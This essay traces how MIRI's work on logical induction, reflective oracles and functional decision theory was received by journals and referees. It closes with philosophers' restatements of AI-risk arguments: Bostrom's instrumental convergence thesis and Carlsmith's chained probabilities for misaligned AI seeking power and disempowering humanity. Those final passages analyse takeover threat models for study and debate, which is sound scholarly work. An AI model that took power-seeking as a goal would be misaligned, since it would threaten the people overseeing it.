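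Suppose the reasoner always charges 30 cents for a share in any claim of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7", although only about one in ten is true. A trader that sells these shares receives 30 cents for each and pays out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The trader risks 70 cents on each share, so if it starts with $70 and keeps ten shares outstanding, it never has more than $7 at stake. As the prover settles old claims, the trader sells new shares, and its profit keeps growing. The reasoner can meet the criterion only by lowering the price towards 10 cents. The limit on losses matters because a trader with unlimited credit could double its stake after every loss and profit even when prices are sensible.

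In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and four colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price never makes them jump from buying to selling. For example, a trader might buy below 10 cents, sell above it, and trade less as the price approaches 10 cents. At exactly 10 cents it makes no trade, so it cannot profit. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. Each day, the reasoner includes more traders from the list of all efficient traders, combines their trades into those of one large trader, and sets prices at which the large trader cannot gain.

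### What was already known

Garrabrant and colleagues presented their criterion as a weaker form of the "Dutch book" arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who held in the 1920s and 1930s that a rational person's probabilities should not let a bookmaker win for certain. They also credited a 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets. But their long section on related work leaves out two bodies of research that are closer to their own.

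One of them is game-theoretic probability. In a 2001 book, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory as a game between a forecaster, who sets prices, and a sceptic, who bets against them with limited capital. The prices fail if the sceptic can become infinitely rich without risking bankruptcy. In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer showed that if the sceptic's strategy is continuous, the forecaster can always find a price at which the sceptic's capital doesn't grow. They called this "defensive forecasting". Their test of bounded risk and unbounded profit and their way of choosing prices are both very close to MIRI's.

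The other is the study of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen, and likewise for other percentages. In the 1980s statisticians pointed out that no deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated for every sequence of outcomes, because it might rain exactly on the days when the rule gives rain less than a 50% chance. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided the problem in 1998 by letting the forecaster randomize, and in 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster removed the need to randomize by using only continuous tests of calibration. The same difficulty arises when a logical inductor prices the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Because traders' trades vary continuously with the price, the price can settle close to 50 cents without any trader exploiting it.

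A specialist in either field would have recognized much of the machinery, but not the application to logic. In the older games, the forecaster learns the outcome after each forecast, whereas a theorem prover can take any length of time to settle a statement and never settles some. Statements also have logical connections, which a trader can use before the prover settles anything. If two statements cannot both be true and each costs 60 cents, a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The method handles both complications by valuing a trader's holdings in every way the current theorems allow. Logical induction is therefore a real extension of earlier work, though a reader of the paper could easily credit its authors with inventing more of the method than they did. The reason they left out these literatures is unknown, though they did say that the works they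 cited were only a small sample.

### The short version and its readers

The full paper runs to more than 120 pages. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) rewrites it for TARK. Its title replaces MIRI's usual term, "logical uncertainty", with one close to the name philosophers use for the problem. The rewritten version also adds a comparison with epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, in which some researchers had modelled agents that don't know every consequence of their beliefs.

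Both versions list properties that a good reasoner should have, and trace most of them to whoever first proposed them. This helps convince readers who don't share the authors' interest in AI, because it shows them that people in their own field wanted the same properties. The long paper lists seventeen properties. Logical inductors satisfy twelve, ten of which follow from the other two. The TARK version lists only those twelve. The five it omits include efficiency, which the authors had acknowledged their algorithm lacks. The TARK version therefore makes the result look more complete than it is, although space was limited.

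They left out the proofs for the same reason. Those are in the long preprint, for which MIRI lists no journal, so publication at TARK is only weak evidence that the proofs are right.

Academics have made little use of logical induction so far. MIRI presented it in 2018 at a joint workshop on applied and economic theory, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). The clearest academic use is "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality", which Oesterheld, Abram Demski and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published at TARK in 2023. The paper extends the idea from predictions to decisions, describing an agent that keeps testing efficient strategies and follows those that deliver the promised rewards. Oesterheld and Demski already worked on alignment, so the paper shows that logical induction can interest an established academic like Conitzer, but hardly that it has spread on its own.

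### Choosing a community and a motivation

An author whose theorem touches several fields has to decide which field's problem it solves. The grain of truth result had an obvious audience in game theorists, who had been stuck on the problem since 1993. The paper still needed a small dictionary, in which a "policy" in reinforcement learning is a "strategy" in game theory, an "agent" is a "player" and a "reward" is a "payoff". The paper on delayed feedback had no obvious audience. Soares predicted that reviewers would sense it was an attempt to fit a problem into a place where it didn't belong, and he agreed that it was.

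Critch could have submitted his result to logicians or game theorists. His first title was "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents". The journal title begins "A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem" and then mentions cooperation and game theory. The new title is clumsy, but it lets a logician see at once that the paper generalizes a known theorem.

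Authors also have to decide whether to mention AI risk. Soares recalled that the paper on reflection in the theorem prover HOL left out the AI motivation. It got the best external review of the three, but one of Open Philanthropy's advisers complained that the connection to safety was missing. An author can satisfy both specialists and safety readers by publishing the theorem in the specialists' terms and explaining its use for alignment in a separate post.

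A paper that leaves out AI needs another reason for its problem to be worth solving. Oesterheld started from a weakness that game theorists could appreciate, and a referee could judge his work without any opinion about AI. In Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, cooperation breaks down unless the two programs are identical. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, they create a chain of simulations that has a 5% chance of ending at each program, so the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. Oesterheld compared this to tit for tat, the well-known strategy of starting with cooperation and then copying the opponent's last move.

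When the readers' field has no name for a problem, the best way to introduce it may be an example in which the standard method fails. MIRI had good examples for both of its papers on logical uncertainty, but left one out and obscured the other with unfamiliar notation.

### MIRI's decision to keep research private

MIRI soon lost interest in this kind of publishing. In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) announced that most of its new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning MIRI would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had begun a new line of research that involved building software, and it did not plan to share the technical details soon.

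Soares mainly worried that ideas for making AI easier to align might also make it more powerful, and that it could take years to find out which ones did. He compared these ideas to probability theory, which was central to developing systems that recognize pictures of cats, though it isn't enough to build one. Researchers aware of this risk had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the ideas private.

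He also thought that writing for outsiders took too much time and achieved too little. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it was doing the research. He complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose point was that its authors had become a little less confused about something. This seems overstated, since TARK had published logical induction the year before. But he also apologized for how poorly his own academic papers had explained what he had been confused about, which an author can fix in an introduction.

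Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from researchers elsewhere. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI held a result back, the more likely someone else was to waste effort finding it independently. He did not mention that the policy also made it harder for specialists to notice when MIRI was reinventing their work.

Nearly all the technical results MIRI listed for 2018 are forum posts, and MIRI kept more of that year's research private than Garrabrant had expected. He had predicted modest progress in decision theory and in how a system can model a world that contains it. He rated the published results in both areas below his prediction, but MIRI warned that these ratings did not reflect its overall progress. Soares had solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda, about systems that trust their successors, and wrote in 2018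 that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming in May 2019.

The policy was probably not the only cause. Most of MIRI's work had also gone to the forum in 2015, and Soares had already cut back on writing papers. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed. MIRI had published so little of this research that nobody outside could tell whether a specialist would have seen the difficulties earlier.

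### Later work on reflective oracles

Most recent submissions have come from people in universities and companies, and reflective oracles have done better with this group than logical induction has. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the program outputs each number with probability one half.

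Game theorists can use this device when players reason about each other. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a player believes that the opponent probably always defects but may be playing tit for tat, the best reply might be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat. The player had not considered this third strategy possible for the opponent, and adding it to the list of possible strategies changes the best replies again. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that already contains its own best replies.

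Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, built such a class, and the paper passed review at UAI. Two of them later helped to correct it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, wrote that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution to the original problem fully correctly. It had concentrated on players who don't know the game and who use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it for a while. The players in the original 1993 problem know the game and maximize expected payoff. The new paper covers both cases, and in both the players end up close to an equilibrium, where none of them can gain much by changing strategy alone.

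Game theorists had also proved that solutions of this general kind are impossible, and Wyeth and colleagues spend a section explaining why those proofs don't rule out theirs. Dean Foster, who also worked on calibration, and Peyton Young considered matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. But a player who maximizes expected payoff has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and a tiny random change to the payoffs almost always makes them unequal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't allow arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's random answers can make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection, although it makes the result look fragile. They concede that it is hard to justify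 assuming that all the players use the same oracle.

In *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* (2025), Wyeth called the paper a "journal version" that was not yet in a journal "because peer review is slow". The abstract presents the result as a solution to a classic problem in game theory and doesn't mention alignment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper by other researchers on learning among several agents, defines a related oracle so that its agents can reason about worlds that contain agents like themselves.

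*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applied reflective oracles to prediction. It came from a fellowship project that Wyeth co-supervised. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that weighs all computable hypotheses and favours simple ones. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Earlier researchers had shown that the ordinary version can fail to learn even this pattern, though a normalized version succeeds.

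Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. Reflective oracles put this hypothesis among the predictor's own, so the predictor's total score can fall short of the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount. The odd bits cancel out, which leaves a limit on the total penalty for the even ones. If the limit were 14, for example, the predictor could give the correct even bit a 50% probability at most 20 times, since each such forecast adds about 0.69 to the penalty. Its forecasts for the even bits must therefore approach certainty. The same method gives a form of calibration that holds for every sequence, so specialists in calibration would be natural referees for it.

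## Submitting decision theory to philosophy journals

A referee can check a proof without liking the result, but decision theory offers fewer proofs, and a philosopher who referees a paper on it may think its main conclusion absurd. MIRI's researchers and a collaborator wrote two long papers defending functional decision theory (FDT). A philosophy journal rejected one, and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted the other. A referee of the rejected paper has published much of his report, so authors can see which of his objections counted against it.

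### Where the theories differ

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the first box is opaque, the second is transparent, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the dominant theory among specialists, an agent compares what its possible actions would cause. Nothing it does now can change what is in the box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the box is to be full. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent compares how well off it would expect to be if it learned that it had taken each action. If it learned that it had taken one box, it would be 99% sure of getting the million, for an expected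 $990,000. If it learned that it had taken both, it would expect a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000.

FDT gives the same figures as EDT for a different reason. The agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would follow if that output were different. Two calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Likewise, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent will usually get the same answer as the agent. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this.

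EDT and FDT come apart if both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it. An agent who can see the million needs no further evidence about it, so under EDT it takes both boxes. Under FDT, it considers what its way of responding to a full box leads to, and takes one:

| | Opaque box: take one | Opaque box: take both | Visibly full box: take one | Visibly full box: take both |
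|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT and UDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |

(The extra $10 comes from the rare occasions when the predictor errs, and the agent finds the second box empty and takes both.)

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reaches these results by choosing a whole policy in advance. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks the agent for $100, and on tails she pays it $10,000, but only if she predicts it would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads. Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory fails in this case, which is why FDT and UDT replaced it, according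 to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies, and this version is hard to tell apart from UDT.

### What Schwarz disagreed with

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thought the theory was wrong and why he had not recommended the paper. He called these separate points.

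Schwarz disagreed most strongly about blackmail. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and you can keep it hidden for good by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT you refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz found this insane, since the blackmailer has already threatened you and you can no longer avoid that. He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

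Schwarz also doubted that FDT agents do better. They receive fewer threats, but when a threat comes they lose far more than a causal agent would. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might accept this trade, but Schwarz thought she could get much the same result from a causal agent with some pride and some concern for others. Such an agent would defy blackmailers and cooperate with its twin.

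In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. If he followed causal decision theory instead, he would remain childless and be happy.

None of this counted against publication. Schwarz wrote that the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either.

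### His grounds for not recommending the paper

Schwarz expects a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clear, correctly describe how it relates to the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. The public preprint differs slightly from the version he read, but readers can still check most of his complaints against it.

Schwarz first objected that the theory kept changing. In some passages the agent asks what would happen if it took one box, and in others what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the second box is visibly empty. In the ordinary English sense, you would get nothing if you took it alone. But if FDT recommended taking it alone, the predictor would probably have filled it. An agent who asks only the first question follows a version of CDT, with some odd beliefs about what would happen.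 Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to use the second question throughout, which would have required rewriting the paper but not changing the theory.

His next complaint was harder to fix. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that FDT gives a different answer is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Mathematicians suppose false things to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. Supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes would therefore imply that the opaque box was empty, but also that it contained a million dollars.

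Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures. This is a weak comparison, because those mathematicians don't know the answer, while the FDT agent in the paper is almost certain that it will take one box when it imagines taking two. Schwarz also asked whether FDT's answers to all other problems would stay the same if it gave a different answer to one. The paper doesn't settle this, and the agent's choice could depend on it.

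The paper also claimed a representation theorem for FDT that probably doesn't hold. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that James Joyce's theorem for CDT applies to FDT as well. Schwarz replied that FDT seems to violate the theorem's first two conditions. The first is that an agent's probabilities still obey the laws of probability after it supposes an action, which fails when the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The second is that the agent is then certain of performing that action. This fails in blackmail cases, because an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing mostly imagines receiving no threat, and so having nothing to refuse. Schwarz would have accepted a paper without any such theorem, so the claim exposed the paper to this objection for little benefit.

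He also thought the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals was unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares limited it to "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in them, and conceded that they couldn't define fairness precisely. A causal decision theorist will answer that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent doesn't control. So FDT does better by this standard only if the reader already accepts its idea of dependence.

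Schwarz found the criticism of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For example, the paper used a sketchy version of CDT by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and ignored most of the detailed ones. It also faulted EDT for medical cases that EDT's defenders had already answered. On this last point, the preprint is better than his report suggests. It calls the main medical case "badly confused" and then gives a stronger one, in which an honest predictor writes to a homeowner about termites that would cost her $1 million. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or if it has termites and she won't pay. Under EDT she pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. If 1% of houses have termites, this policy costs her $990 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

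Schwarz recommended that the journal allow a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision, so the editors rejected it, which he thought understandable when leading journals accepted fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that the authors were rejected for being outsiders, and blamed a presentation that was much less clear and accurate than it could have been. This is believable, since he was willing to see the paper again and anyone can check his complaints, though he can't speak for the editors. The preprint also contains slips he doesn't mention. It gives the same sum as $999,000 in one place and, correctly, as $990,000 in another, and a blackmail example uses an error rate of 0.011% where the argument needs about 0.11%.

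### Gauthier, Fisher and other precursors

Schwarz's remaining complaint was that FDT reinvented earlier work. He thought it closely resembled David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, neither of which the paper mentioned.

Gauthier assessed dispositions before he assessed acts. He called a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. In the prisoner's dilemma, some people are disposed to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, and others always do what is best for themselves. If people can see each other's dispositions, then with Howard's payoffs two cooperative people get 2 points each, while someone who always looks out for himself gets 1 because nobody cooperates with him. Gauthier concluded that the cooperative disposition is rational, and that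 the acts it leads to are rational too.

His critics mostly attack the final step, from dispositions to acts. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raised this objection on LessWrong in 2010. It describes an "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology" and points out that someone might reward a disposition without making the resulting acts any more reasonable. So at least one forum author had connected Yudkowsky with Gauthier seven years before the FDT preprint.

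Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, points out problems in Gauthier's version and tries to repair them. He judges a disposition from a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape it before the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the critical point comes before the prediction. Being disposed to take one box then causes the predictor to fill it, so the agent takes one box without supposing anything mathematically impossible.

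Fisher's theory and FDT therefore agree about the standard case. They seem to disagree if a predictor studied the universe before the agent was born, or if a copy of the agent developed independently on a distant planet. The agent's disposition can't have caused the prediction or the copy's choice, but FDT still links each of these to the agent's own choice because the same function produces both.

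Yudkowsky had made the point about early predictions himself. During a discussion of timeless decision theory, a LessWrong reader sent a link to Fisher's paper and said it had taken about 15 minutes to find. Yudkowsky replied that Fisher was working in the right direction but wasn't quite there yet. So he knew of this work and thought it fell short, though he may have forgotten it by the time he wrote the journal paper. Either way, the referee had no chance to read why he thought so.

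Other philosophers had proposed similar ideas. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice" in 1990, in which an agent carries out its earlier plan even if another option now looks better. In 2010 Christopher Meacham described a "cohesive" theory, in which the agent follows the plan that looked best given its initial beliefs. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box, and endorsed committing to this before meeting a predictor.

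| Precursor | What the agent acts on | What FDT or UDT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | The disposition with the best expected results | A rule for single choices, even if nobody can see the disposition |
| Fisher | The disposition that was best at the critical point | Predictions and copies that the disposition could not have caused |
| McClennen | A plan it has already made | Plans it would have made but never did |
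| Spohn | An early commitment to take one box | Copies that no commitment could influence |
| Meacham | The plan that was best given its initial beliefs | Very little, in the case of UDT |

Dai's original post appeared a year before Meacham's article, so Meacham can't have influenced it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Meacham, Spohn and a 1994 article by Gauthier in one sentence about "ideas reminiscent of FDT", but their preprint doesn't compare FDT with any of them. MIRI had known of Meacham and Spohn for some time, as both are in the references of Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

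FDT isn't a simple reinvention, because no one in the table explained the link between an agent and its copy by the fact that both compute the same function. But Yudkowsky and Soares could not define this part of their theory. Schwarz asked why the agent couldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is perfectly possible and close to what Fisher had proposed. Comparing FDT with Fisher's theory would have forced Yudkowsky and Soares to answer this question and made their case much stronger.

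### The paper that a journal accepted

The accepted paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", is slightly older. MIRI announced it in March 2017 and described its co-author Ben Levinstein as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it by the time of MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* and published it in May 2020 with Levinstein's name first.

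Newcomb's problem has divided philosophers for decades, and few change sides because of it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) instead used problems they expected to make even causal decision theorists uncomfortable. In the title case, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He predicted yesterday where you would be, and he is never wrong. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Whichever city a causal agent expects to choose, it sees a reason to choose the other.

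They then added a third destination. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but if you die there you can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Surviving is worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is now free:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

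Wherever Death is, going to Aleppo is better than climbing, so a causal agent never climbs. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so only the payoffs on the diagonal are possible. The causal agent gets 0, and an FDT agent climbs and gets 500. Someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes will probably defend the causal agent here too, so the case isn't neutral, but that person then has to defend choosing a certain 0 over a certain 500.

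The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats opponents more carefully than the FDT paper does. It follows Joyce's account of how a causal agent should think about Death's visit. The agent keeps adjusting its expectations until both cities look equally good, at 50.05% confidence that it will stay. Levinstein and Soares then object that the agent may still pay $1 to die in Aleppo. They also discuss an alleged counterexample to their own theory, based on a case of Joyce's.

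They also claimed less. They wrote that FDT needs a better theory of mathematically impossible suppositions to succeed, and kept to problems where they thought it was clear what the agent should suppose. They conceded that Newcomb's problem couldn't settle the dispute, and didn't claim to have a representation theorem. In the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the "fatal counterexamples" to CDT and EDT in Soares and Levinstein's 2017 workshop version became just "counterexamples" in the published version.

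Fuller citation of precursors doesn't explain why the manuscript was accepted. Like the FDT preprint, it names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier's 1994 article in a single sentence and omits Fisher and *Morals by Agreement*. It also uses Pearl's version of CDT, which Schwarz had criticized when the other paper used it. Its citations are better mainly where it describes the views it attacks. Levinstein presumably knew which objections a referee would raise, but I can't tell from the record who wrote what. The journal's reports aren't public, and luck also matters when nearly all submissions are rejected.

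### MacAskill's critique and the replies

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill read the FDT preprint and a revised version of the accepted paper, and posted his objections on LessWrong in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He noted that many people on forums like LessWrong took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and that few academics had publicly explained why.

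MacAskill's main example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. You are alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should take the left box, because if your decision procedure chose it, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thought that under any acceptable theory, people who know for certain what each option will bring should take the better outcome.

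MacAskill also argued that it is often unclear what FDT recommends. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares had accepted this result for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. MacAskill replied that the argument for taking one box had never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He added that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer may be computing a different function, or people there may write positive numbers that way.

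Like Schwarz, MacAskill found the claim about getting the most utility ambiguous, because the best procedure for an agent to follow over its lifetime may differ from the standard that makes a single act right. He preferred to apply causal decision theory to acts and to character separately. A causal theorist could then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that it is still best to be a cooperative person.

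Abram Demski replied that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several theories, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. He thought UDT clearly defined the best policy as the one with the highest expected value according to the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. By that standard, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in a trillion trillion times. Another commenter asked what the predictor's simulation of you had seen. If it saw no bomb, you can take the right box whenever you see one and still benefit from being predicted to take the left.

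Demski's standard is precise, at least for problems with one agent and no uncertainty about mathematics. But it won't persuade someone who thinks you should act on what you now know, including that there is a bomb. MacAskill had seen the standard in Demski's comments on a draft and found it striking that the FDT paper didn't mention it. A paper on UDT that stated this standard on its first page could also have avoided impossible suppositions in many of its examples.

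The replies to Schwarz mostly addressed his disagreement with the theory and ignored the reasons for his recommendation as a referee. One commenter argued that his examples were impossible because a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz answered that he had meant very reliable predictors, who sometimes err. A LessWrong author responded to the example about having children by comparing people whose fathers had followed the same theory as they do, and pointed out that the agent who follows causal decision theory would never have been born. This changes the problem, since Schwarz had asked about someone who already exists. The same author skipped Schwarz's list of unclear points as irrelevant to his purpose, although a revised paper would have had to address them.

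### FDT and UDT in print

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) treated FDT as one of a family of non-standard theories, along with Fisher's and Meacham's, and raised a new objection. A demon finds out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1 million in a box only if you would have taken both boxes there, so people disposed to take one box do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares had excluded such cases as unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem from the one it faces. Schwarz saw no reason to call this demon less fair than Newcomb's predictor. A commenter replied that people in ordinary life often reward the trustworthy and seldom punish them. This is a better defence than calling the case unfair, but it makes FDT's advantage depend on what the world is like.

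Schwarz's two pieces and MacAskill's are among the most detailed criticisms by philosophers, and none of them is a journal article. Academics get little credit for refuting a preprint, so the shortage of published replies is weak evidence about FDT's quality. "Cheating Death in Damascus" remains the main defence of FDT in a philosophy journal, and its authors planned it as the first in a series. Demski wrote a paper on UDT in 2025, and one of its referees has assessed it publicly.

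Most of the discussion is still on forums. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes treating the theory's advice as cooperation with one's past self, and its author claims little originality for the substance. This framing makes the advice easier to accept and brings it close to the view McClennen defended in 1990.

### A checklist for authors

An author who plans to send a new decision theory to a philosophy journal can use the two papers and their critics as a guide:

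1. Write the decision rule as one formula and work every example from it, including the informal ones. If an example needs a different reading of the rule, change the rule or drop the example.
2. For each precursor, find a problem in which it and the new theory recommend different acts. For Fisher, a prediction made before the agent's birth would do. If there is no such problem, present the paper as a new argument for the older theory.
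3. Define success before claiming to do better than other theories. Say who would reject the definition, and include a case in which the new theory loses.
4. If part of the theory is undefined, say so in the introduction and choose problems that don't depend on it.
5. Check the conditions of a borrowed theorem one by one, or leave the theorem out.
6. Ask a defender of each rival theory whether the paper describes it correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares had talked to Joyce in 2015, so a request to read two pages would not have been unreasonable.
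7. Remove slips in the arithmetic before submission, because a referee who finds one will trust the harder steps less.
8. After an invitation to resubmit, answer every point in a letter to the editor, including the points you reject. An objection to the theory itself may need only a paragraph, while an unclear definition may mean rewriting half the paper.

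## Rewriting AI risk arguments for philosophy journals

Yudkowsky and Soares asked philosophers to accept a new theory of rational choice. Philosophers have said more about arguments from the same circles that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Since 2010, several philosophers have restated these arguments for academic readers, some to defend them and others to test them. Most reached weaker conclusions than those of the informal versions.

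### From Chalmers to Carlsmith

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By 2010 people discussed this idea mainly on web forums, in popular books and at events like the Singularity Summit. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought it a shame that academics had not taken it up. His article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) turned it into an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI as intelligent as people. The second is that if there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any person. The third is that if there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers added the condition that nothing prevents this, such as a disaster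 or a decision to stop.

The argument depends most on its last premise, which requires each generation of machines to improve on its predecessor by a similar proportion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, fifty generations multiply the starting level by more than 100. If the gains halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers stated this assumption separately, which made it easy for critics to find. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses from philosophers, economists and AI researchers, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012.

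His article also gave later critics something to cite. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the hypothesis depends on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas get harder to find and one slow step in research can hold up the rest. He also answered the two defences he considered leading, Chalmers's article and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad's evidence about growth mostly dates from before AI systems did much AI research, so it needs updating. But he could say exactly which premise he rejected and why Chalmers's support for it was inadequate, which is much harder to do with a view spread over hundreds of blog posts.

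Bostrom had published his own rewrite, "The Superintelligent Will", in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. It named two claims that alignment researchers still use. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar claim about "basic AI drives" at a small conference in 2008.

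Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, finished a much longer treatment in 2021, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?". He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become feasible | 65% | 65% |
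| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

He later raised the total to more than 10%. The figures are guesses, but readers can use them to see which step they disagree about. A known drawback of long chains is that someone who is 90% confident of each of six premises ends up only 53% confident that all six are true, and people may be reluctant to go much above 90% for any claim about the future.

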